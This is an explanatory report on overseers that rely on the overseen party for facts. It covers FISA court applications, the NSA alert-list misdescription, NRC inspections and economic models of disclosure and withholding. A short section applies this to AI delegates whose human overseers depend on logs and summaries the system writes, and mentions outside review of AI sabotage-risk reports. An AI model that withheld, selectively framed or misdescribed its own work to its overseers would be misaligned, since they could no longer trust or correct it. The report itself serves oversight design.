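# Oversight Bodies That Depend on the Overseen Party for Information

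## Formal independence and dependence on information

An *overseer* is a body with formal authority to approve, review or sanction another party's conduct. The *overseen party* is the agency, company or AI system whose conduct it reviews. For example, judges grant or refuse police requests for search warrants, legislative committees monitor intelligence agencies, regulators inspect nuclear plants, and auditors examine company accounts.

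People who design oversight bodies rightly worry a good deal about *formal independence*, meaning an overseer's freedom from the overseen party in appointment, pay and decisions. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, Nilsen (2026) reports the view of Allison MacFarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that the Fukushima meltdown in Japan came after years of collusion between the government and the plant's operator, including "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems.

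Formal independence does not determine where an overseer gets its facts. A judge with life tenure, whom the police can neither dismiss nor overrule, may still know only what the police have told her about a case. *Information dependence* means that the overseen party produces, selects or describes most of the overseer's evidence. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) observed that firms nearly always know more than the agency about their own risks, costs and the ways they could change, but that scholars of regulation had given this gap little sustained attention.

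Three American bodies come up repeatedly in this report. The first is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on government requests to wiretap or secretly search people suspected of acting for a foreign power. Its proceedings are *ex parte*, meaning the judge hears from the government but not from the target.

Congress also has two intelligence committees, one in the Senate (created in 1976) and one in the House (1977), which review secret programs and authorize spending on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* says that the earlier oversight subcommittees generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, until press reports of abuses led to inquiries such as the Church Committee's. The law now requires the agencies to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed".

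The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects civilian reactors. It typically keeps two resident inspectors at each plant, but they cannot watch everything, and the agency describes its program as scrutiny of "carefully selected samples" of plant activity. For the rest, it relies heavily on what plant operators record and report.

### The chain of reports

Overseers rarely hear a fact from the person who first knew it. For example, a fact in an application to the surveillance court can pass through many people before it reaches a judge. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the steps.

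Suppose an informant tells an FBI agent that a man is working for a foreign intelligence service. The case agent, who may not be the informant's handler, fills in a request form with the facts that establish probable cause. Supervisors and FBI lawyers approve the form. A lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division then drafts the application from the form and whatever else the case agent supplies, and the case agent confirms that the draft is accurate. Senior officials sign it, and the judge who reads it relies on the government's declaration that its facts are sound.

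A sequence like this, in which each party relies on the one before, is a *chain of reports*. A fact can be lost at any link. The informant may keep quiet about a grudge. The handling agent may know that the informant has been wrong before, and the case agent may not ask. If the case agent leaves an awkward fact off the form, the lawyer has no sign that it exists. The lawyer may also remove a qualification while tidying the draft.

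Even small losses like these can matter. If each of the three hand-offs (informant to agent, agent to lawyer, lawyer to judge) preserved 90% of the awkward facts, only about 73% would reach the judge. This figure is illustrative and assumes the losses are independent. In practice, everyone between the informant and the judge is working on the same application and wants it to succeed, so facts that hurt it are probably the most likely to go missing.

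Information can also change as it passes from one person to another. A footnote in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case about false statements in warrant applications, describes an earlier affidavit in which an FBI agent named Moore swore that a suspect managed a meat market. Moore had heard this from another agent, McCormick, who had supposedly heard it from a Chicago police officer. The officer later testified that he had never told McCormick this. McCormick was in hospital during the trial, and the defendant did not pursue the discrepancy. Moore may have sworn in good faith. The Court took it as a premise that police cannot protect one officer's deliberate lie by passing it through a colleague who does not know it is false. But enforcing that premise requires someone to trace the statement back to its source, and the judge who issues the warrant is the last person to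 receive it.

### Who controls the evidence

An overseer can get information without waiting for the overseen party to volunteer it. A useful way to sort these methods is by who decides what the overseer receives.

| Source | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered by the overseen party | The overseen party | A manufacturer that can control a hazard cheaply tells the regulator about it, knowing that its rivals will pay more |
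| Demanded from the overseen party | The overseer chooses the question, the overseen party writes the answer | In January 2009 the surveillance court ordered the government to explain a breach of its orders |
| Observed directly | The overseer, within the access and hours it has | A resident inspector watches work at a nuclear plant |
| Supplied by third parties | The third party | In *Franks*, the defendant asked to question two of his co-workers about what they had really told the police |
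| Leaked by insiders | The individual insider | People inside the tobacco industry gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) information that its own laboratories could not find |

The power to demand information is a limited remedy for dependence. An agency needs legal authority to use it, and Coglianese and colleagues note that the FDA had no general subpoena power in its tobacco inquiry. A firm that receives a demand can contest it through several stages of review. Most importantly, the agency has to know what to ask for. A firm answering a precise request seldom adds anything the agency did not ask for, whereas a cooperative source will answer follow-up questions and supply the background.

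Direct observation avoids that trouble, since an inspector can notice something nobody thought to ask about. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," a member of the nuclear regulator's staff told Nilsen. It is also the most expensive source for the overseer. An internal document that Nilsen's news organization, CNN, saw in 2026 proposed cutting the regulator's annual inspection hours by 40%, though officials said the resident inspectors would stay. By May, Shelley Moore Capito, chair of the Senate committee that oversees the regulator, was praising it in *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* for having "re-baselined" its inspection programs to save staff and money.

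In practice, overseers mix these sources, which can hide how much of the information the overseen party controls. The nuclear regulator's quarterly assessment of each reactor combines inspection findings with nearly 20 performance indicators. The Union of Concerned Scientists, or UCS (2011), an advocacy group that has followed the program for years, points out that the reactor owners report the indicators.

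### Four failures

Evidence from an overseen party can mislead in four ways, which call for different remedies. The Inspector General's audit contains examples of three. Since 2001, the FBI's Woods Procedures have required agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in a surveillance application. After an earlier review found serious errors or omissions in all four applications to surveil Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, the auditors sampled 29 applications. They could check only 25 against their files, because the FBI could not find the original files for the other four. The Justice Department later reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications.

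A *false statement* asserts something untrue, whatever the motive. One application listed the target as returning from a particular country of concern, but according to the supporting document he was returning from a different continent. This may well have been carelessness.

A *material omission* is the omission of a fact that could have changed the overseer's decision. FBI agents have to tell the judge how reliable each informant is. One application relied on two informants but included the required statement for only one.

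*Selective framing* presents a true fact in a way that suggests something the whole record does not support. One application accurately reported that the target had expressed support for a certain organization. But according to the FBI's own evidence, he made the remarks to provoke a response from law enforcement officers, and the judge reading the application had no way to learn that. The Department classed this as a failure to include context, and framing does usually work by omission. It needs a separate name because an application can mislead in this way even when every sentence matches the file.

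The last failure involves *facts that the overseen party itself does not know*. In March 2009 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) reviewed a program under which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. The court had allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers that met a standard of reasonable suspicion. But from the program's start in 2006, the NSA had compared incoming records every day with an "alert list" of numbers, and it had told the court that all the foreign numbers on the list met the standard. As of January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11%) met it.

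The NSA lawyer who drafted the first description had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, and nobody corrected it. The agency said that the people reviewing the draft had understood its terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. A duty to tell the truth does little against this kind of failure, because a party cannot disclose what it does not understand. However, the court was relying on the NSA's own account of its ignorance. The judge accepted that officials had not understood the process well enough, but he also wrote that one of the agency's readings of his court's orders "strains credulity".

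### Why omissions are the hardest to notice

An overseer can test a false statement by checking it against the document that is supposed to support it. The Woods Procedures work this way, starting from each statement and looking for its support, and so did the Inspector General's audit. The auditors said they did not try to determine whether agents had omitted relevant information, so their findings cannot show how many inconvenient facts were left out of the applications. To find those, a reviewer would have to start from the case file and ask what ought to be in the application, which takes far longer and requires judging what is relevant on every page.

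The overseen party often also judges whether its errors are material. The Justice Department, which made the 209 errors, classed four as material and said that none had affected the court's findings of probable cause. The Inspector General took no position on materiality, so the reassuring finding that only four errors could have mattered is the department's own.

Legal remedies are also better suited to false statements than to omissions. In *Franks* the U.S. Supreme Court gave criminal defendants a way to challenge a warrant after the search. The defendant must point to a particular false statement and offer proof that the officer made it deliberately or recklessly. The judge then sets the false material aside and asks whether the rest still justifies the warrant. An omission gives the judge nothing to set aside. Courts can instead ask what would have happened had the missing fact been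 included, but somebody has to find it first. In an ordinary prosecution the defendant may well find it, because he knows his own life and eventually reads the affidavit. People targeted under the surveillance court's orders generally never get that chance.

An oversight body also can't infer much from silence alone. In some economic models, a reader forces disclosure by treating silence as a bad sign, but the reader has to know that there was something to disclose. *Franks* describes the opposite situation, in which a magistrate in an ex parte hearing "has no acquaintance with the information that may contradict" the officer's account.

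### Why legislatures accept the dependence

Legislatures have three main, defensible reasons for still creating overseers who rely on the people they oversee for information.

The need for secrecy is most obvious in searches and spying. A suspect who learns of a warrant application can destroy the evidence, so the court has to hear the application without him. The intelligence committees oversee classified programs that outsiders cannot lawfully examine, so most of the journalists, rivals and academics who might otherwise contradict an agency are unable to.

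The cost of gathering information independently matters for nearly every oversight body. Coglianese and colleagues describe how David Kessler, as FDA commissioner, had government chemists investigate whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. The chemists ran hundreds of tests, virtually around the clock, and found nothing useful, although the companies already had the answer. Nuclear regulators reason similarly about existing test results. If the Energy Department has tested a reactor fuel, "the NRC is not going to recreate that," Nuclear Regulatory Commission chairman Ho Nieh told senators in May 2026, as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

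The Commission has since adopted a rule that lets reactor applicants reuse data from Energy and Defense Department projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* describes a dispute over the rule that is partly about information dependence. The Commission says it will still review every application independently. Opponents say some of the data may be restricted as classified, which could put it beyond independent civilian oversight. Both could be right, because independent reviewers can still lack evidence.

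Expertise is the hardest of the three to acquire. In its 2009 order, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court conceded that it "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor the telephone program because of the program's scale and the executive branch's expertise in national security, but added that it no longer had the confidence such reliance requires. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that the intelligence agencies have grown faster than Congress's ability to develop expertise about them. Overseers can also lose expertise. Bradley Crowell, a nuclear commissioner, told the May hearing that his agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior specialists, and had hired 59.

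Coglianese and colleagues argue that some dependence is worth having, because a regulator on good terms with a firm may learn things that a subpoena would not reach. In their view, a limited amount of "regulatory capture" can serve the public if the firm gives up useful information in return, though they warn against relying unthinkingly on a single firm or industry. An overseer may therefore have to give up some of its distance from the overseen party to learn more, and better rules about appointments and pay do not remove that trade-off.

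### AI delegates

An *AI delegate* is an AI system with authority to act for people who can review or withdraw that authority. A company might let one write and run the company's software or manage a long research task. The company's staff oversee the system and have complete formal control over it, since they can shut it off. But they may learn about its work largely from logs and summaries that the system itself produced.

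The old reasons for accepting dependence apply here with some force. Repeating the delegate's work would cancel the savings that justified delegating it, and the delegate may know more about the task than the person checking it. Reviewers from outside the company also face commercial secrecy, and they rely on reports from the company's staff, who in turn rely on reports from the system.

Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating new facts about an AI system from analyzing existing evidence, two jobs that people often lump together as outside assessment. He suspects that in the period of greatest risk, only a small share of the relevant facts should come from third parties, with companies reporting the rest. An outside analyst would then work several steps away from whoever established each fact. The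 evaluation group METR has already analyzed existing evidence in this way, when it reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models.

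## What an informed party discloses and what it withholds

Depending on overseen parties for information would do little harm if they had good reason to reveal the truth anyway. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when they do. Most of the models concern salesmen, borrowers and company managers, but oversight has the same structure, in which one side knows the facts, the other has to decide, and the informed side wants a particular decision.

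What an informed party discloses depends heavily on whether the listener can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication on this basis, into models where the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie about it and models where it can say anything.

### Verifiable evidence and unraveling

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number. He can print it on the box, print something vaguer but true, such as "at least three", or print nothing. He cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later at no cost.

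Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers start by assuming an unlabeled box holds the average, 50. Every seller with more than 50 apples then gains by labeling his box. Buyers notice that the remaining unlabeled boxes hold 25 on average, and pay accordingly. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples respond by labeling theirs, which lowers the average of the rest to about 12. This repeats until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from a label, and buyers are right to assume that an unlabeled box is empty. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

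Grossman's buyer needs only one inference, that a seller with even three apples would have said so. By the same logic, she takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result for a seller with many pieces of data, and he had regulated firms in mind as well as salesmen. He reasoned that a seller can always show everything, so he will be vague only if vagueness leads the buyer to an estimate at least as high as the truth. But a buyer who understands how sellers behave cannot overestimate them on average. Since her estimate is never below the truth and does not exceed it on average, it must always equal the truth, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

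The argument needs strong assumptions. The party cannot lie, and showing or checking evidence costs nothing. The overseer knows that the party has the evidence and which way it wants to push her, and a worse estimate leads her to a decision that is worse for the party. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few real overseers could do.

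If all of this held in practice, rules that compel disclosure would be largely unnecessary. Grossman asked what such rules add to a ban on lying, and in the apple market they add nothing.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to review only some of the data. The seller then reports his most favorable items, and the buyer assumes that everything missing is no better than the worst item she saw. Suppose a plant has 20 independent test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and a regulator can read five. The plant sends its best five, which average about 0.86. A naive regulator takes that as typical, but a more careful one works out that the 15 missing scores probably average about 0.38 and lowers her estimate for all 20 to 0.5. She can make that correction only if she knows that the plant ran 20 tests, so it would be simpler to choose the five herself.

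### When the overseer cannot tell whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move a firm's share price without changing its future earnings. The explanation economists now associate with Dye drops the assumption that investors know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

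In a simple example, the quality of a party's conduct is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With probability *p*, the party has evidence that proves its quality. Otherwise it has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. The overseer rates a silent party at the average quality of all silent parties.

A party with evidence will show it only if the truth beats the rating that silence earns. So there is a threshold, *t*, below which parties withhold, and *t* must equal the rating for silence. Two groups stay silent. A share 1 − *p* of all parties have no evidence, and their quality averages 0.5. A share *p* × *t* have evidence of quality below *t*, and theirs averages *t*/2. Setting *t* equal to the average of the two groups together gives:

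*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*]

Multiplying out leaves *p* *t*² + 2(1 − *p*) *t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, which has one positive solution:

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.707/1.707, or about 0.41. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.316/1.316, or about 0.24.

| Chance that a party holds evidence | It withholds evidence of quality below | Share of all parties that withhold | Share of silent parties that are withholding |
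|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

The overseer already discounts silence, so she is not fooled on average, but she cannot tell which silent parties are hiding something. When half of all parties have evidence, more than two-thirds of the silent ones are hiding nothing. When 90% have evidence, fewer parties are silent for lack of it, so only about the worst quarter of those with evidence can withhold it. But because more parties have evidence, the share of all parties that withholds it barely changes.

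As a result, parties that truly have no evidence are rated too low. At *p* = 0.9, they get a rating of 0.24, although their quality averages 0.5. A party hiding bad evidence gets the same rating, about twice what it deserves on average.

A party may also have a legitimate reason to withhold information. Economists call information *proprietary* if releasing it would hurt the firm, for example by helping a competitor. An intelligence agency may similarly need to protect classified sources. An overseer who is told "we can't show you that" will have difficulty judging whether the reason is real, because a party hiding bad news can give the same one.

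The example takes *p* as fixed, but parties partly choose what they know. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender who decides what to learn before she reports, when learning takes resources. Such a sender has little reason to learn facts that she would only withhold. An overseer may then face a party that withholds nothing because it deliberately avoided learning what it would have withheld.

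A low rating for silence can also make parties investigate themselves more. Suppose a party does not yet know its quality. If silence earns the average rating of 0.5, evidence would help the party only half the time, by an average of 0.25 in those cases, so it would give up at most 0.125 of a rating point to get the evidence. If silence earned zero, the same evidence would be worth 0.5.

### Statements that nobody can check

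Much of what an overseer hears is not evidence. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course gives the worst case, in which a firm asks job applicants how good they are and all of them say they are good.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests are close enough. The informed party then reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

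Suppose a plant's safety is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The regulator wants her rating to match it, and the operator wants a rating 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rating and the one it wants. Exact reporting cannot last. If the regulator took the operator's figures at face value, an operator whose plant's safety was 0.5 would report 0.6. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would start reporting 0.7, and before long his figures would be uninformative.

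Vaguer reports can remain credible. If the operator can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *x*, the regulator rates a "low" plant at the middle of its range, *x*/2, and a "high" plant at (1 + *x*)/2. An operator exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two messages, so the rating he wants, *x* + 0.1, must lie midway between the two ratings. This makes *x* 0.3 and the ratings 0.15 and 0.65. The operator on the line wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each.

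The same reasoning applies to any number of ranges. If the operator's bias is *b*, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need lengths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which do not fit between 0 and 1. Two ranges, of 0.3 and 0.7, do fit. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the upper range would have to be longer than the lower one by at least the whole scale, which leaves no room for a lower range, so the operator's words convey nothing.

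Having two messages rather than none cuts the regulator's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. An admission of trouble is more precise than a reassurance, even when the informed party is only mildly biased and follows the convention faithfully. "Low" places a plant in the bottom 30% of the scale, whereas "high" covers the other 70%, from mediocre to excellent.

Crawford and Sobel also found that, under some further assumptions, the listener learns more from the most informative of these arrangements as the two sides' preferences converge. This gives some theoretical support to Coglianese and colleagues' case for staying on good terms with firms.

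Grossman described how a party can back a claim that nobody can yet verify by tying money to an outcome that becomes visible later. A lawyer cannot prove his skill to a client, but he can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and only $1,000 for a loss. A seller who refuses to guarantee his product against breakdown gives buyers reason to suspect it. An overseen party could similarly accept a fixed consequence if a particular failure occurs. This works only if outsiders can see the failure, and a secret program can go wrong for years without a visible one.

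### Paying to check, and deterrence

An overseer can usually find out the truth, but doing so takes money or other resources. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what two parties should agree in advance when only one of them will see the outcome. For example, a firm borrows money for a project, and only the firm will know how much the project earned.

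The best arrangement in Townsend's main model resembles ordinary debt. The firm owes a fixed sum, and an audit takes place only if the firm says it did too badly to pay. When the firm does well, it owes the same sum whatever its exact earnings, so it gains nothing by slightly misstating them and nobody needs to check. Audits are therefore reserved for reports that would benefit the firm if false. For a borrower, those are reports of poor results, but for a nuclear plant they are mostly reassuring reports, which overseers may be least inclined to question.

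Townsend then found that the lender can audit a random selection of the firm's reports of poor results, and the threat of an audit keeps the firm honest at a lower cost. He regarded this as a major criticism of his simpler scheme. Both schemes assume that an audit reveals the truth without error, which is least plausible when the party under review is more capable than its auditors.

Random checks work only if the party expects to do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. For a party that cares only about its average gain or loss, this becomes the *deterrence condition*:

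probability of detection × penalty > gain from deceiving the overseer

The penalty here means everything the party loses if the overseer finds out, including the gain itself. A severe penalty can make up for rare checks. In an extreme case that Townsend discusses, where there is no limit to how severe the penalty can be, the probability of checking can fall almost to zero.

Combining different ways of detecting a deception can deter it even when none of them would alone. Suppose a firm gains $1 million by leaving a fact out of a report and would lose $4 million if the overseer found out. The overseer's own inspections would reveal the omission 20% of the time, for an expected loss of $0.8 million. Records held by one of the firm's customers would reveal it 10% of the time, for an expected loss of $0.4 million. With either check alone, the omission pays. If the two checks are independent,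 at least one would reveal the omission 28% of the time, raising the expected loss to $1.12 million, which is more than the firm gains.

If the overseer uses both routes and they are independent, the firm escapes detection only when both fail, which happens 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. The chance of detection rises to 28% and the expected loss to $1.12 million, so the firm does better to report the fact, which would not be the case with either route alone.

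The combined chance of detection depends on the two checks being independent. If the inspectors and the customer both relied on a log that the firm keeps, one false entry could defeat both checks, and the combined chance might be no better than 20%. This is one reason financial auditors write directly to a client's bank.

A penalty cannot make a party disclose facts it does not know, and the NSA gave that kind of ignorance as its explanation for the alert list. The overseer must also be willing to impose the penalty. If she would impose it in only three cases out of four, the firm's expected loss falls from $1.12 million to $0.84 million, and the omission becomes profitable again.

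### Putting the theory to use

The most direct lesson is to ask for evidence that someone can check instead of assurances and summaries. This is often easier than it sounds. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) assumes that managers can make verifiable announcements and, in discussing that assumption, notes that they acquire private information by reading and drafting budgets. An overseer can ask for those budgets.

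She should find out which records exist, though, before asking what they contain. An index of every test, a numbered log or a rule requiring the party to keep a particular file all move *p* closer to 1, which makes it harder for the party to hide information by staying silent. An index also lets her choose her own sample, so she doesn't have to rely on the plant's five best scores.

A reviewer can apply *adverse inference*, which means treating missing evidence as unfavorable to the party that could have supplied it. This rule suits the case of the FBI's missing Woods files. Agents had a duty to keep those files, so the possibility that a file never existed was no excuse. A strict reviewer would treat the statements in the four affected applications as unsupported until someone produced the documents.

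Applying the rule everywhere would be a mistake. In the uniform example with *p* = 0.9, suppose the overseer rates every silent party at zero. Everyone with evidence discloses it, but the 10% who have no evidence also get zero, and the overseer's average squared error is about 0.033. If she instead rates silence at 0.24, some parties conceal their evidence, but her error falls to about 0.019, the lowest possible with any rating for silence in this example. The harsh rule makes sense once she has established that the evidence exists, or that the party had a duty to keep it. It may also make sense where approving something dangerous is far worse than refusing something safe.

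### Overseers that cannot afford to refuse

All of this assumes that the party loses something by staying silent. The buyers in these models can always refuse to buy, and Grossman's consumer compares the product with the best alternative. Many overseers have no good alternative. A court that refuses a wiretap may lose track of a real spy, and a regulator that closes a reactor forces a region to get its electricity elsewhere. If the overseer needs what the party provides, the party may doubt that she will ever punish it for withholding information.

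The uniform example shows when that doubt is justified. Suppose *p* is still 0.9, but the overseer makes a yes-or-no decision and needs the service badly enough to approve anything with an expected quality of at least 0.2. The silent parties are the 10% with no evidence and another 18% whose evidence shows that their quality is below 0.2. Their average quality is 0.24, which is above her threshold, so she approves all of them, including the 18% she would have refused had she seen their evidence.

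The overseer could announce in advance that she will refuse anyone who stays silent. But when a silent applicant arrives, refusing would leave her worse off, and the applicant knows it. Milgrom excludes such empty threats from his model by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after every report. If the overseer needed the service less and set her minimum quality at 0.3, the silent parties would fall short of it, and every party with evidence of quality above 0.3 would disclose that evidence.

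This objection probably defeats any scheme that relies on an overseer shutting down something she cannot do without. Partial sanctions are less vulnerable to it. Milgrom's buyer chooses how much to buy, and buys a little less when the report is a little worse. An overseer can often do the same by approving a program for three months instead of a year, narrowing its scope, or requiring extra inspections until the missing records appear. These steps do her little harm, so the party has reason to expect them.

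Rules fixed in advance can also help. In Townsend's model, the lender and borrower agree on the terms of auditing before either knows the outcome. They need to do so because a lender who trusts the contract to keep the borrower honest will later see little point in paying for an audit. A law that makes a sanction automatic takes the choice away from the official who would be tempted to waive it. But the legislature may need the service just as badly, and it can amend the law.

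Asking for original documents and an index of records takes less nerve than refusing approval, but if the party withholds the index, the overseer again needs a credible threat. Third-party evidence avoids more of this difficulty, because a customer's records or an opposing advocate can supply the missing fact even when the overseer cannot credibly threaten the party that omitted it.

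## Legal duties of candor and the court that hears one side

In an ordinary lawsuit, each side can mostly leave the other to find the weak points in its argument. When a court hears only the government, no opponent is present to supply facts the government left out, so American law requires the government to supply them. This is a *duty of candor*, a legal duty to give the overseer true and complete information, including facts that hurt one's own case. The government owes this duty to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and must point out the weak points in its own argument there.

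### How an application reaches the judge

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) originally gave the court seven judges, whom the Chief Justice chose from the federal trial courts, according to the Federal Judicial Center. By 2013 there were eleven, who took turns serving a week at a time in Washington. That July, Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, described their work in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

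Justice Department lawyers normally submit a near-final draft, known as a "read copy", at least seven days before they want a decision. One of the court's lawyers reads it, often calls the department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The judge can then signal approval, ask for more facts, propose conditions or call a hearing. The department then files a final version, sometimes with changes, or drops the request.

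By that stage, the FBI's director or deputy director has certified that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to collect foreign intelligence, and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or another senior official has also approved the application. To grant it, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses, or is about to use, the telephone line or other facility in question. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the government must apply again.

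Critics often point out that the court approves more than 99% of applications. Walton replied that this statistic counts only final applications and omits those the government changed or withdrew after learning that a judge was unhappy. He added that ordinary courts had refused only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012. The court then began counting its interventions, and Vote Smart's *FISA Court* (2013) reports that a quarter of requests were substantively revised.

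So calling the court a "rubber stamp" is probably unfair, but these figures measure only how closely it examines what is in an application. When the court's lawyers telephone the government, they reach the lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence who drafted the application, and those lawyers may not know what an agent has withheld.

A judge who holds a hearing can question a witness from the agency under oath. Until July 2021, however, a manager at headquarters swore to the facts in an FBI application. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that these managers typically had no in-depth knowledge of the case and relied on the field office to confirm the facts.

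### What the duty requires

An officer who applies for an ordinary search warrant knows that a defense lawyer may one day read the application. But nobody with a motive to find an omission is likely to see a FISA application, so the court has to rely more on the applicant's duty of candor.

The court put the duty in writing in its Rules of Procedure. The version in force in 2013 dated from November 2010. Under Rule 13, if the government discovers that it misstated or omitted a material fact in what it told the court, it must immediately tell the judge in writing. It must also correct the error, explain how it happened, and state what it will change and what it will do with any information it obtained as a result. The rule has a parallel requirement for surveillance that broke the court's orders. Rule 11 requires the government to point out any new technology or legal question in a request,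 which a judge might not otherwise recognize as new.

The duty to correct an error begins only when someone in the government "discovers" it, so the duty does not cover errors that go unnoticed because an agency never compares its programs with its descriptions of them. The rules also do not define "material", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*. FBI policy treats a fact as material if it is relevant to the finding of probable cause, and the Office of Intelligence, which drafted the application, decides whether an error is material.

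In August 2013, the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had broken privacy rules thousands of times a year since 2008, citing an internal audit leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Judge Walton told the newspaper that his court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received (The Japan Times, *Secret court's effectiveness dependent on U.S. government being honest, top judge admits*, 2013). The court could not independently establish how often the government broke the court's rules, or check the government's claim that the violations were unintentional. *Post* reporter Carol Leonnig gave a practical reason in PBS NewsHour's *Surveillance court can't stop NSA from violating privacy*: the court had five staff lawyers, who read the reports of violations and passed the most serious to a judge.

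Walton also said that his court was in the same position as any other court in investigating violations of its orders. Trial courts don't employ investigators either, but when a company ignores an ordinary court order, the party that won the order usually notices and complains. In one of the NSA's violations, a switch misread Washington's area code, 202, as 20, the country code for Egypt, and the agency stored records of calls from Washington. The callers didn't know about this, so they couldn't complain to a court.

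### Programs authorized on a false description

The NSA's alert list is the best-documented case of the court approving a program it did not understand. The false description first appeared in a report the agency filed in August 2006 with its first request to renew the telephone program. A judge held a hearing on the request and asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the report was accurate to the best of their knowledge. A witness who believed the description could honestly affirm it, and this witness may well have done so. The NSA repeated the description in similar form in every later report until December 2008.

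The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court listed other violations in its March 2009 order. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the telephone records without realizing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the court's standard. The NSA retrained the analysts and changed its software so that users had to acknowledge when they entered the database. Two analysts then searched 280 more unchecked numbers, apparently after the new software was fully in place. Walton concluded in the order that the program's privacy protections had "never functioned effectively".

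The court also depended on the NSA to tell it how useful the program was. Nearly all of the records concerned people who were not under investigation, and Walton wrote that this would ordinarily be enough to refuse the request. The court had approved it anyway, partly because the NSA swore that bulk collection was the only effective way to keep track of its targets. After nearly three years, the government could cite three preliminary investigations and 275 reports that the NSA had sent to the FBI. Walton did not find the opening of a preliminary investigation particularly significant, and he told the government to explain how the results justified continuing the program.

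The Department of Justice (2009) conceded that the descriptions were inaccurate and that the court's order had not permitted the NSA to use the alert list as it did. It still asked the court to leave the order unchanged.

The duty of candor arguably worked here, since the court learned of these violations from the government's own notices and might not have learned of them without the duty. But the correction came more than two years late, and in the meantime judges kept renewing the program based on the false account.

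Two years later, the court had to deal with misdescription again. Truthdig's *Judge Calls Out Feds for Repeated ‘Misrepresentation’ in Secret FISA Court* quotes a 2011 opinion by Judge John Bates, who had issued the 2010 rules. Bates recalled the 2009 finding and concluded from the government's own submissions that the NSA had also gathered electronic records before it had approval, possibly in violation of federal law.

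### The Woods Procedures, step by step

For applications against individuals, the FBI has a safeguard of its own. In November 2000, the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from counterterrorism investigations. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which it intended to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes them in roughly this order:

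1. The case agent assembles a Woods File, which must contain a document supporting every factual statement in the application. The agent also searches FBI databases to find out whether the target is the subject of a criminal investigation or has worked as a source for the FBI.
2. If the application relies on an informant, the case agent asks the informant's handling agent, or that agent's supervisor, to confirm the description of the informant's reliability.
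3. As the lawyers revise the draft, the case agent makes sure that the file still supports the wording. Headquarters supplies any further documents.
4. The case agent signs a form affirming that each statement is accurate and that the file supports it.
5. The agent's supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form.
6. A manager at headquarters verifies, under penalty of perjury, any facts that only headquarters can check.

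The application can then go to the court. For a renewal, the case agent has to re-verify every fact carried over from the previous application.

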